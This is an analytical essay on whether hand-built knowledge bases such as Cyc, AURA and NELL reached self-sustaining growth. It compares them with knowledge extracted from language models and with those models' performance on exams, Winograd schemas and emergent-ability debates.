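Cycorp, the team with by far the most prior knowledge, came last on these scores, but part of the gap had little to do with knowledge. When its program couldn't prove any answer to a multiple-choice question, it tried to rule answers out. Sometimes it was left with several, and the professors gave no credit for such responses. SRI and Ontoprise both got about 70 percent on the multiple-choice section, while Cycorp got slightly over 50 percent. If Cycorp had matched them there, its total would have risen from 37 to about 43 percent, almost level with Ontoprise. Cycorp did slightly better than the others on the section with longer, mostly numerical answers.

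The section most relevant to the breadth hypothesis had 25 free-form questions. Vulcan designed them to go somewhat beyond the syllabus, to see whether the extra general knowledge available to SRI and Cycorp would help. Some called for a little common sense. One asked why tap water conducts electricity well when pure water doesn't. SRI scored about 35 percent, clearly better than the other two. The organizers were surprised that Cycorp hadn't done better, and suggested that its engineers might not have been able to use what Cyc contained.

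Cyc's existing knowledge saved some work on explanations. SRI and Ontoprise had to write English templates for their rules, while Cyc could already put any step of its reasoning into English. But it had trouble leaving steps out. Some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages, with so much arithmetic that the chemistry was hard to find, and the professors gave it the lowest marks.

The pilot is therefore good evidence that Cyc's larger knowledge base gave Cycorp no large advantage on this exam. It can't show that the extra knowledge was useless or harmful. The exam had 168 parts, so the choice of questions alone could account for a gap of several points. The teams also differed in much more than the size of their knowledge bases. SRI had four chemists helping it, while Cycorp and Ontoprise relied on engineers and later said they would use subject experts if they did it again. Running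 Cycorp's system again without the general knowledge would have been a cleaner test.

Chemistry was also an unfavorable subject for Cyc. Vulcan chose it because the questions needed little reasoning about uncertainty or diagrams. A textbook supplies most of what a student has to know, so a program might answer most of the exam without knowing anything about everyday life. Cycorp used only a small part of Cyc, so the result is weak evidence of what the whole system could do.

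### Why the programs failed

The teams examined every point they had lost, which comes close to testing whether failures came from missing knowledge or from other causes. Some did come from missing knowledge, as several of the programs contained too little information about net ionic equations, which show only the particles that take part in a reaction.

Other statements had been entered but were wrong, often because the engineers didn't know chemistry. SRI's engineers wrote that only positively charged ions can be Lewis acids (substances that accept a pair of electrons). Any chemist would have known this was false. They also assumed that every question about an ionic equation would involve chemicals in solution, but one was about a chemical heated to 300°C.

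On a few questions, the programs had the relevant knowledge but no way to use it. One question asked for the difference between the two 3s in 3HNO₃. The small 3 is the number of oxygen atoms in each molecule, and the large 3 is the number of molecules. All three knowledge bases could represent that distinction, but none of the programs had a method for comparing two concepts and stating how they differ, so adding more chemistry knowledge would not have helped.

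Another question on which all three failed badly is a good example of brittleness. It asked for the acidity of an extremely dilute solution of phenol, a very weak acid, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual shortcut multiplies the acid's equilibrium constant by its concentration and takes the square root:

√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

This corresponds to a pH of about 7.4, which is slightly alkaline. An acid can't make pure water alkaline, so a student should realize something has gone wrong. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water produces by itself, which usually don't matter but here outnumber those from the acid. To answer, a program has to detect that its result is impossible and identify the assumption that caused it. Cyc's much larger store of knowledge did not enable it to do this.

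### How 37 percent became a human-level score

The Halo organizers reported that all three systems performed at a level comparable to the human median. A later account of the project, Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues (2010), in *Project Halo Update*, put the same results at between 30 and 50 percent correct. Both descriptions come from the same scores. AP exams are difficult, and the examiners convert marks to a scale from 1 to 5. SRI's 49 percent corresponds to a 3, which is enough for credit at many universities, and the average student gets 2.82. (That figure is a mean, although the organizers' summary refers to a median.)

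The comparison with students favors the programs. They covered 70 pages instead of the whole syllabus, had experts to translate the questions from English, and lost nothing for guessing, while students lose marks for some wrong answers. In a later phase of Halo, 67 pages on much the same topics covered 11 percent of the AP chemistry syllabus. If the pilot's pages covered about as much, and SRI's program got nothing right outside them, it would have scored roughly 5 percent on a full exam. The claim that it would earn a 3 assumes that someone had encoded the rest of the syllabus equally well.

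Encoding the rest would have been expensive, since each team's work cost about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. SRI's team spent 28 person-months, or about eight working days a page. Its members estimated that 10 to 20 percent of their chemistry knowledge base came from their existing general library, a share similar to what SRI had found in the DARPA program. They expected much of the general knowledge they added to be reusable too. But Cycorp had not yet shown that it could merge its Halo chemistry knowledge into the rest of Cyc, so it wasn't clear that each project would make the next one cheaper.

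### AURA and the effect of more hours

For the next phase, Vulcan wanted subject experts to enter the knowledge themselves. SRI, the University of Texas and Boeing built a system called AURA for this. Someone with a graduate degree in biology, chemistry or physics took 20 hours of training and then encoded selected textbook pages. Other people, with four hours of training, asked questions in simplified English.

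An expert highlighted a passage and drew a diagram of what it said. For a passage about cells, AURA would suggest concepts it already had, and the expert would link "cell" to "ribosome" and "chromosome" as its parts. AURA turned the diagram into rules. The expert could also mark having a nucleus as sufficient for a cell to count as eukaryotic. If someone later described a cell with a wall, a nucleus and a large vacuole, AURA could infer that it was eukaryotic.

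For AURA's final evaluation in 2008 and 2009, experts who had worked with the developers for months built one knowledge base each for biology, physics and chemistry. On practice questions that the experts had seen in advance, AURA scored between 70 and 80 percent in every subject. On new questions, it scored 47 percent in biology, 36 percent in physics and 18 percent in chemistry. (The evaluation's text gives more than 40 percent for physics, but its chart shows 36.) The chemistry expert had fitted the knowledge base too closely to the practice questions, and experts had no way to enter into AURA the procedures that some of the new questions required.

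Even the scores on new questions are probably higher than AURA would get in ordinary use. The people asking the questions knew the correct answers, so they could tell when a rewording had worked. They also split each multiple-choice question into several simpler ones and left out details that AURA couldn't handle.

In biology, the evaluators then measured how scores changed with the hours spent entering knowledge, which almost nobody else had done. They used 50 new questions, chosen so that AURA could answer many but not all of them.

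| Author of the biology knowledge base | Hours of entry | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Newly trained biologist | 120 | 21% |
| The same biologist, continuing | 300 | 60% |
| Experienced expert | 120 | 60% |
| Experienced expert | 600 | 76% |

The new biologist gained about 0.18 points an hour over the first 120 hours and 0.22 over the next 180. The experienced expert's knowledge bases gained 0.5 points an hour up to 120 hours, but only 0.03 an hour between 120 and 600 hours. These rates resemble the curve that Lenat and Feigenbaum drew, in which returns rise slightly at first and later fall a long way.

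Both parts of this pattern have simpler explanations. The new biologist said that the extra time had given her a much better understanding of AURA, so her rate may have risen because she was getting better at the work rather than because her knowledge base was larger. The expert had probably encoded the same material before starting the 120-hour version, which would make its first hours look unusually productive. Even if there is a bend, it concerns competence on 44 pages of biology and is not evidence of a threshold for knowledge in general.

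The AURA experiments also did not test whether a physicist makes faster progress, or gets better scores on new questions, when the system already contains chemistry and biology. The people who encoded the three subjects worked separately, each starting from the same small library of general concepts and some basic material about their own subject. If breadth matters as much as Lenat and Feigenbaum thought, each subject should take less time to encode than the last.

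In a further trial, three biologists in India worked as a team on the same biology pages, some drafting material and others combining it. They scored 75 percent on the full set of new questions, compared with 47 percent for SRI's own expert. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SRI had already used those questions and its staff gave the project a lot of support early on. But the team spent about 360 hours in total, roughly the same as the three newly trained biologists, while SRI's expert had spent 600. How people organized the work seems to have mattered more than how many hours they spent.

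## Attempts to make a knowledge base fill itself

Cyc's builders, including Lenat, wrote in *Searching for Common Sense* (Matuszek, Witbrock and colleagues, 2005) that twenty years of hand entry had given Cyc enough common sense to begin "increasing its own store of world knowledge", which they called its most important task. If they were right, people should have spent less and less time on each new statement as Cyc took over the work.

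### Reading the web into Cyc

Matuszek and colleagues described a program that searched the web through Google and turned what it found into statements in Cyc's logical language. They called their results preliminary and expected the process to become faster, more accurate and more automated. In *Automated Population of Cyc* (2006), Shah, Schneider and colleagues described a related system that collected and checked facts about named things, such as people and organizations. They wrote that filling Cyc had been manual "until very recently".

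People who reviewed sentences that Cyc had acquired by reading in 2006 judged about half of them correct. That was respectable for software of the time, but accepting every such sentence would have added about as many errors as facts to the knowledge base.

Facts about named people were also among the easiest for a program to find, because writers state them outright. Cyc's builders had spent most of their effort on knowledge that writers leave out, so even a program that read perfectly would have found little of it on the web.

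In 2009, researchers in New Zealand used Wikipedia to enlarge the common-sense knowledge in ResearchCyc by 30 percent, with accuracy they considered impressive. This large gain took them little labor because Wikipedia's volunteers had already done most of the work. The researchers pointed out that such free resources represented far more effort than the roughly 900 person-years that had gone into Cyc by then. Importing an encyclopedia is a good way to enlarge a knowledge base once, but doing it again requires another encyclopedia.

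### Why six pages of chemistry were hard to read

Israel, Clark and colleagues (2006) studied an easier version of the problem in *Reading to Learn*. They rewrote six textbook pages on acids and bases by hand as about 280 sentences of simplified English. A program then translated the sentences into logic, using the vocabulary of SRI's knowledge base from the Halo pilot.

One of the sentences was "Acids cause some dyes to change color." In the Halo knowledge base, only events could cause things, and an acid isn't an event. The sentence also leaves out that the acid has to touch the dye, and that the dye can't already be the new color. "Some dyes" means every sample of certain kinds of dye, but the program translated the sentence to mean only that each acid affects some dye. The program didn't make the inferences that people make without noticing, and Israel and colleagues found the resulting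 logic largely unusable.

They also tried rewriting the text to include everything its author had meant. This produced logic that a program could reason with, but only because a person had supplied the missing knowledge.

The experiment supports Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that a program needs a lot of knowledge before it starts reading. The Halo knowledge base had only about 3,000 concepts, so its failure is not surprising. Cyc had far more everyday knowledge, but its reading was still wrong about half the time. Israel and colleagues recommended a program that repeatedly uses what it has already learned to interpret more text.

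### The Never-Ending Language Learner

Carnegie Mellon University ran a program of this kind for years. The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, started reading the web in January 2010. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. They supplied 10 to 15 examples of each and a collection of 500 million web pages. NELL then repeated four steps:

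1. It looked for patterns in how web pages mention the examples. Names of cities, for instance, often follow "mayor of".
2. It used the patterns to find new candidates.
3. It accepted a candidate if one of its methods was very confident or if several methods agreed.
4. It added the accepted candidates, which it called beliefs, to its examples and started again.

After 67 days and 66 rounds, NELL had added 242,453 beliefs. About 95 percent of them only placed something in a category. The researchers checked a sample of 100 beliefs from each third of the run. The last column is the number of beliefs multiplied by the share judged correct.

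| Rounds | Beliefs added | Judged correct | Correct beliefs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | About 80,000 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | About 55,000 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | About 43,000 |

NELL began the last third of its run with about 166,000 beliefs to learn from, but it added only about half as many correct beliefs as in the first third. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's learning curve, by contrast, the rate of learning rises as a system's knowledge grows.

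Some of the decline occurred because NELL learned the easiest facts first. Its mistakes also led to more mistakes. It had correctly learned that cookies are baked goods. It then learned from web pages about browser settings that baked goods appear in the phrase "X are enabled in", so it accepted "persistent cookies" as a baked good. Its list of card games filled up with phrases from casino spam. NELL added 2,472 card games in the last third of the run, and all 25 that the researchers sampled were wrong.

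People supervised NELL lightly at first, spending a few minutes at a time approving or rejecting the inference rules it proposed. Later, staff and visitors to its website also marked wrong beliefs, about 85,000 of them over its first 802 rounds. By July 2017, NELL had collected about 117 million beliefs, but only 3.81 million of them were high-confidence.

The team also tested whether NELL read better as it learned more. They retrained it on copies of its knowledge base from 12 points between 2010 and 2016, had each version extract beliefs from the web, and judged about 11,000 of the results by hand. Later versions were more accurate. This is some of the best evidence for Lenat and Feigenbaum's idea that a program with more knowledge learns more easily, although the later knowledge bases also contained people's corrections.

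But better reading did not produce faster growth. NELL accepted about 3,700 beliefs per round in its first 66 rounds. The 3.81 million high-confidence beliefs it held after 1,064 rounds average about 3,600 per round. The comparison is rough because NELL limited how many candidates it considered in each round and later deleted some old beliefs. Still, its growth looks much closer to steady than accelerating.

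One reason is that new facts became harder to find. NELL found most of the world's countries early and then kept looking for more. Its list of emotions began with common ones like gladness and loneliness and eventually reached "cavilingness". NELL also couldn't change some parts of itself, such as its method for finding noun phrases, and it had no good way to represent time. Only its programmers could remove those limits. According to the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2024), NELL ran for about eight years, until 2018.

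### How checking limits growth

A program that often misreads text can still save labor if people check its work. Cyc's builders needed about 80 minutes to write a rule. Suppose a person can check a machine's proposal in 10 minutes and half the proposals are right. Each accepted rule then takes 20 minutes of checking, so the knowledge base grows four times as fast.

One person working 2,000 hours a year could add 6,000 rules a year instead of 1,500. A staff of ten could add 60,000 instead of 15,000, but their yearly rate would be the same in the tenth year as in the first.

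In general, if writing a rule takes *w* minutes, checking a proposal takes *c* minutes, and a share *p* of proposals are right, checking is faster than writing by a factor of

*wp*/*c*

If the staff in this example checked every proposal, even a program that read perfectly would make them only eight times faster. If only one proposal in eight were right, checking proposals would take as long as writing the rules by hand. A decline in accuracy like NELL's, from 90 to 57 percent, would reduce the speedup from 7.2 times to 4.6 times.

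Growth can accelerate only if checking gets faster as the base grows. A larger base could help by rejecting proposals that contradict what it already contains. NELL did this by rejecting proposals that would put something in two categories that can't overlap. But a false statement that contradicts nothing in the base, such as a plausible but wrong birthplace, would pass this check. In a talk on building large knowledge bases, Paulheim (2017) listed "quality cannot be maximized without human intervention" as one of the field's lessons.

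### Volunteers and imported data

Another way around the bottleneck is to recruit more people, which Cyc's builders put little effort into at first. Provo describes a 2013 talk in which Guha, who had left Cyc in the 1990s, contrasted Cyc with later web projects. Guha said Cyc's builders had expected it to "wake up" and had not focused on getting many people to contribute.

Open Mind Common Sense, which began at MIT around 2000, asked volunteers to type everyday facts in ordinary English. It collected about a million statements from some 15,000 people. Researchers turned them into ConceptNet, a network of simple links, such as the one between a knife and cutting. Freebase, another volunteer project, kept its format simple so that anyone could contribute. Google bought it in 2010 and later closed it. Wikidata, which started in 2012, combines volunteers' entries with whole imported datasets,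 such as library catalogs.

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano et al., 2025) compiles the sizes of the main public knowledge bases. Cyc is included here for comparison.

| Knowledge base | Main source | Things described | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Volunteers and imports | 113 million | 1.62 billion |
| YAGO 4.5 | Wikidata | 50 million | 140 million |
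| DBpedia | Fact boxes in Wikipedia articles | 3.8 million | 75 million |
| Cyc | Paid staff | Not published | About 30 million |
| NELL | Automatic reading | 1.9 million | 12 million |

Wikidata has more than 50 times as many statements as Cyc and reached that size in about a third of the time. It grew quickly because many people worked on it and could import existing records in bulk. By July 2026, over a third of the things it described were scholarly articles. Wikidata's growth shows how well volunteers can assemble records, but it isn't a crossover to a knowledge base that fills itself, because the existing statements don't produce the new ones.

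In *How much is a triple?*, Paulheim (2018) estimated the cost of a triple, a three-part statement such as "Paris, capital of, France". He put the cost at $2 to $6 when people write it and 1 to 15 cents when a program extracts it. Cyc was near the top of the manual range, based on a total cost of $120 million. Freebase was near the bottom, in an estimate that included a price for volunteers' time.

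The cost per statement is low for automatically built knowledge bases partly because they reuse other people's work. DBpedia's software converts fact boxes that Wikipedia's editors had already filled in. The projects' statements also serve different purposes, so a lower cost per statement doesn't make a project better value.

### A billion facts and a million rules

Weikum (2021) observed that Cyc was rich in general concepts but short of individual people, places and things. The web projects are nearly the opposite. A table in *How to Build a Knowledge Graph* (Kärle and Simsek, 2019) lists about 118,000 individual things and 45,000 categories for OpenCyc, compared with 570 million things and 1,500 categories for Google's Knowledge Graph.

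This difference affects what a program can work out. Suppose a knowledge base holds the birth and death dates of a million people, and one rule, that two people can have met only if their lifetimes overlapped. The program can use them to exclude a meeting for many of the 500 billion possible pairs. Without the rule, it couldn't exclude any, even with a billion more facts about where people were born, what they wrote and which prizes they won. The rule is just as useless without the dates. But once the base has a few thousand dates, adding more lets it answer the same question about more people, while a new rule can let it answer a new kind of question.

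Simple formats also make some rules hard to write. The fact that Chemnitz is 75 kilometers from Dresden involves two cities, a distance and the relation between them. One recent knowledge base, which has more than 207,000 relations, fits this into a three-part statement by making Dresden part of the relation, "distanceToDresden". A person could write one rule for a general distance relation, stating that distances are the same in both directions, but relations like this one would require a separate version of the rule for every city.

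### Extracting knowledge from language models

The base with the Dresden relation came from a large language model. The program that built it prompts the model for facts about one thing, then for facts about each other thing mentioned in the answers. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used this method to extract 100 million statements from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for $14,000. Ghosh and colleagues found that about 75 percent were accurate and that many were inconsistent, ambiguous or made up.

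Some of the trouble arose because the early versions treated everything with the same name as one thing, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* shared an entry. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, gave each thing its own identifier and a short description. They then used a model to compare each new mention with the most similar existing entries and decide whether it referred to something new. When they identified things by name alone, their knowledge base contained 365 members of the eurozone. The new method cut this to 30, still more than the actual 21.

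The new version, GPTKB 2.0, started from the engineer Vannevar Bush and in 70 days produced 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million things. It mostly used GPT-5.1 to supply the facts and a smaller model to sort them. The model calls cost $6,992, or about a fiftieth of a cent per statement, not counting the researchers' time or the far larger cost of training the models. In a sample of 1,000 things, 36.8 percent had no entry in Wikidata.

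People checked 200 statements from GPTKB 2.0 and found 94.5 percent true. Some of the apparent improvement on 75 percent may come from the descriptions of the things the statements are about, since a statement about Munich is easier to confirm if the reader knows which Munich it refers to. In *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a language model with web search judged 92.8 percent of statements true when it could see these descriptions and 80 percent when it couldn't.

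If errors are independent, the improvement, whatever its source, would raise the share of five-statement chains that are entirely correct from 24 to 75 percent. The base still contains about two million statements that the human check would not have counted as true. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which describes a tool for building such bases on any topic, warns that the tool deliberately records a model's false statements along with its true ones, and that checking them requires outside evidence.

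Automatic checking could remove the limit in the earlier illustration, because it needs no staff time for each statement. The language model's overall assessment of GPTKB 2.0 was close to the human one. But the model's ability to check statements came from training and web search, not from the size of the knowledge base.

In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested whether extraction ever ends when it is restricted to small topics, including ancient Babylon. With GPT-4.1-mini, all ten standard runs on Babylon ended after about three hours, with an average of 1,670 things and 11,700 statements. The researchers stopped Llama 4 Scout after four days, when it had produced 2.5 million statements and was still running. Most of these were invented or irrelevant, such as entries about Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Judged only by its number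 of statements, the Llama run could have been mistaken for a knowledge base that had begun to grow by itself.

### Whether this is the predicted crossover

GPTKB 2.0 gained more statements in 70 days, without people writing any of them, than Cyc did in four decades. GPTKB 2.0 is well past a crossover if that means only that a machine adds statements faster than a staff could.

Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted that the base itself would make the program better at acquiring knowledge. In GPTKB 2.0, however, the new knowledge comes almost entirely from the language model. The program uses the stored entries to choose its next query and avoid duplicates, but the model doesn't learn from them. If someone deleted the base, GPT-5.1 could produce a similar one in another 70 days.

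The choice of model also strongly affects the yield. In a test on 100 things, GPT-5.1 typically gave 47 statements about each, GPT-5-mini gave 33 and GPT-5-nano gave 8. The knowledge base's growth gradually slowed over the first 500,000 things the program asked about, and the program matched a mention to an existing entry about four times as often as it created a new one. The process can extract only what the model learned in training, so adding later events means running it again with a newer model.

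GPTKB is therefore a partial written copy of what a learned system contains. It is useful for inspecting that system, but it isn't evidence that a knowledge base can grow on its own. Lenat and Feigenbaum may still have been right that a good reader needs an enormous amount of prior knowledge, since GPT-5.1 has a great deal of it. But GPT-5.1 acquired that knowledge by training on text, without anyone first writing a million frames by hand.

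## Learned systems on the same problems

Large language models such as GPT-5.1 get their abilities by learning to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, without people entering knowledge one statement at a time. They now do much of what the builders of knowledge bases set out to achieve, including working out what pronouns refer to, drawing everyday inferences, answering textbook questions and translating English into logic.

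### Winograd schemas

Lenat's team examined random pieces of ordinary text to find common sense that writers leave unsaid. Lenat and Marcus give the example of someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". "Its" refers to the horse, but would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". From this the team would write down that horses have heads, that barns have roofs but no heads, and that a horse keeps the same head for life. Before entering a statement, they looked for the most general version that was still usually true, such as "animals have heads".

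Sentence pairs like these are Winograd schemas. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), a proper schema has to be easy for people, and neither word statistics nor a web search should reveal the answer. Word statistics can reveal the answer in the horse and barn example, because "the horse's head" is much more common than "the barn's head". Lenat's example of the police and the demonstrators is a better test, since either group could fear violence.

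In 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google reported that language models correctly answered about 64 percent of a standard set of 273 questions, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By 2019, large models scored over 90 percent. Nobody had given them rules about police or demonstrators, so Lenat was wrong that statistics could not resolve such cases.

He was right that writers don't state common sense, such as the fact that barns have no heads, but it still affects what they write. People write about horses' heads and hardly ever about barns' heads, so a model can learn the difference from which words appear together.

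The early scores overstated the models' ability. Researchers found that simple word associations were enough to answer some of the questions. Scores also fell after changes that wouldn't confuse a person who understood the sentence, such as a different tense or gender, or a synonym. Marcus similarly complained in 2023 that language models tended to answer a question correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others.

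By 2025, researchers were using Winograd-style questions mainly to look for such weak spots. *WinoWhat* rewords the sentences in WinoGrande, a larger set in the same format. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) compares how models do on human and machine translations of WinoGrande. Cyc has no published score on any of these sets, so the comparison with hand-built knowledge has results only for learned systems.

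### Everyday inference and exams

Lenat and Marcus collected mistakes that no person would make. In one, ChatGPT answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. In others, it gave wrong answers about whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe and whether a skateboard would work as well with wheels that weren't round.

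They blamed the training text for leaving out what everyone already knows. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe returns millions of pages on related questions but none on that one. If they are right, more text would not help much, and someone would have to supply the missing statements.

Some later failures instead occur because a system doesn't use knowledge it has. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) measures whether language models take account of unstated constraints. Suppose someone who lives a minute from a car wash wants to wash their car and asks whether to walk or drive. Walking is usually good advice for such a short trip, but the car has to get there too. A model that recommends walking would almost certainly agree, if asked, that you can't wash a car you left at home. It already has the relevant knowledge, so adding that statement to its training text might change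 nothing. QMR had much the same problem when it ranked the right disease 156th.

Another weakness is that the probabilities models assign to sentences do not reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones, as *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found. These probabilities are not the same as a model's answers to direct questions, so the finding is better evidence of what models learn from text than of how often they mislead users.

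Language models did much better on textbook questions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 4 out of 5 on the AP chemistry exam and 5 on the biology exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 2 in chemistry and 4 in biology. The best program in the Halo pilot performed at the level of a 3 in chemistry, but only on the small part of the syllabus that people had encoded for it. GPT-4 took whole exams in ordinary English, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for them.

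GPT-4 had an advantage over the Halo programs because its training text contained many chemistry textbooks' worth of explanations and worked problems. But Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted a machine to acquire knowledge this way, by reading. Textbook questions soon stopped being a serious challenge, and researchers began testing systems on harder problems. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that a system from the startup Harmonic won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

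### Turning English into logic

The Halo teams needed people to translate every exam question into a logical language. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's language. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation amazed the Cyc team at first glance. Then they noticed that it said the date had touched the object, used the wrong names for several relations, and had no term for "you". They still thought it might be easier for Cyc to repair such a translation than to start from the English.

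By 2026, language models could translate whole mathematics papers into Lean, a programming language for definitions and proofs that a computer can check. Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that in February, translating a paper was far from trivial and the resulting code was extremely poor. Within a month, Taylor and a colleague had translated two of their own papers. By November, more than a dozen mathematicians in their field had done the same, and one who had never used Lean before March had produced several million lines of code.

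Mathematics is an unusually favorable subject, because its terms have exact definitions and Lean rejects any proof with a gap. But Lean doesn't check whether a statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Someone could easily write this in Lean for "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed, even though it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

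A true statement of the wrong theorem is harder to notice than a false statement, which has no proof and so would be caught when someone tried to prove it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, or 13 percent, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily have assumed so.

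Everyday English is harder still. When SRI's program misread "Acids cause some dyes to change color", no compile error exposed the mistake, so a person had to notice that the logic didn't match the sentence.

### Breadth without hand entry

Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that broad knowledge makes a machine flexible is separate from their claim that people must first write down much of that knowledge.

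Language models support the claim about breadth. GPT-4 passed exams in many subjects without specific training for any of them. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists analogical reasoning, legal reasoning and an understanding of numbers among the abilities researchers have reported in models that weren't explicitly trained for them. Hand-built systems never showed this range. XCON couldn't configure another line of Digital's computers until people had entered a great deal of information about that line's parts.

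The support is only moderate, because language models differ from Cyc in much more than breadth. They learn methods as well as facts. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a study by Lu and colleagues, who attributed many surprising abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. In-context learning is a general skill, and a program could in principle have it without knowing much about the world. A cleaner test of breadth would be to train two identical models on equal amounts of text, one on text from a single field and the other on text from every field, and compare them on problems that neither set of texts covers.

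The claim about explicit knowledge held up much worse, since language models learned from text without hand-written frames. A defender could answer that the knowledge is still hand-written in a sense, because people wrote the text. But they wrote it for other people, in ordinary language, and left out most of the common sense that Cyc's builders spent decades entering.

Language models are also evidence against the "Knowledge Is All There Is" hypothesis, because they depend on network designs and training methods that researchers developed long after 1987. Training on the same text with the machines and best learning methods of 1987 would not have produced GPT-4.

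Lenat was still confident in 2016 that learned systems would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. He told MIT Technology Review that playing chess and Go well was very different from holding "prolonged conversations that cause you to make decisions involving human life". Language models have since learned to hold such conversations, but Lenat's case is stronger on how far people should trust them with those decisions.

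### The dispute over sudden abilities

Language models also revived the idea of a threshold. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model does no better than chance at a task until its size or training computation passes a certain point, and then its score rises well above chance. Such tasks include multi-step reasoning and translating from a few examples.

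Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these leaps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Such scoring could also have made XCON seem to improve suddenly. As an invented example, suppose a task takes ten independent steps, and each tenfold increase in computation halves the error rate per step. The same arithmetic applies at other rates.

| Computation | Accuracy per step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Whole task right |
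|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 100 | 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 9.75 | 78% |

Each increase in computation raises the models' partial-credit scores by less than the one before, but their all-or-nothing scores rise by 10 percentage points, then 24, 25 and 18. These gains follow the shallow, steep and then flattening curve that Lenat and Feigenbaum drew for knowledge. A short test makes the rise look even sharper, because the smallest model would score exactly zero on about three in four 50-question tests, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

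When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, most of the leaps turned into smooth curves. They allowed that some leaps might be genuine.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it improves smoothly under a finer measure. For someone who needs the whole task done, the jump in usefulness is real. Digital's customers could not use a computer order with one part in the wrong place, and a model that finishes 60 percent of such tasks is much more useful than one that finishes 11 percent. But that jump is not evidence that anything changed abruptly inside the model.

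Du and colleagues found abrupt improvements on some tasks, even with continuous scores. They compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by their size. Performance on these tasks stayed at chance until the loss fell to a threshold. They proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

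Sharp changes also occur while a single model is training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they shifted together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported leaps but not all. Abrupt changes appear in continuous scores, in errors on individual examples and in models' internal representations. Researchers still can't say which changes in behavior reflect a change in mechanism.

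Thresholds seem to exist in learned systems, but they are weak evidence for the single, general transition that Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted. The leaps in language models are specific to particular tasks and happen at different points, so a model that suddenly learns arithmetic may still be unable to do something else that people find just as easy.

### Lenat and Marcus's case for explicit knowledge

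In 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed 16 abilities that a machine should have before people rely on it where mistakes have serious consequences. These include deduction, keeping track of what people believe, revising old answers when new information arrives, and recognizing the limits of its knowledge. They put explanation at the top of the list, meaning that the machine should be able to justify every step of an answer and identify the source of every fact it used.

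"Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI" (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) argues that language models produce text that is plausible but not necessarily true. When a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer, it cited a nonexistent article in a real journal, credited to people who had published there. Cyc can list every fact and rule behind a conclusion, along with the arguments against it.

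They wanted to combine Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a language model's statements, infer further consequences from them, and supply the reasons. It could also generate millions or billions of common-sense statements for training new models. A language model could also generate new statements for Cyc, which Cyc would correct and test against its existing knowledge.

Their best example of combining statistics with explicit reasoning came from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Researchers had a database of patients' genomes and diseases, but most of the correlations they found between mutations and diseases were noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation. In one case, a mutation lay next to a gene whose protein could speed up a reaction, which led about ten steps later to weaker bones. Such a chain might also imply that the patient would have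 slightly more vitamin D than usual, which the researchers could look up.

This is a sensible use of a knowledge base, because the explanation leads to a prediction that doesn't depend on the original correlation. A wrong chain of reasoning would often lead to a wrong prediction about vitamin D. But Lenat and Marcus don't report how many of Cyc's explanations passed such checks, or how often a specialist would have found the same ones.

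Their criticism of language models is still partly valid. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* argues that models were still unstable and brittle in 2025. Even in GPTKB 2.0, people could not confirm roughly one in twenty statements. A language model can write out its reasons, and with a search tool it can cite real sources, but the reasons are also generated text and may not match how it reached the answer.

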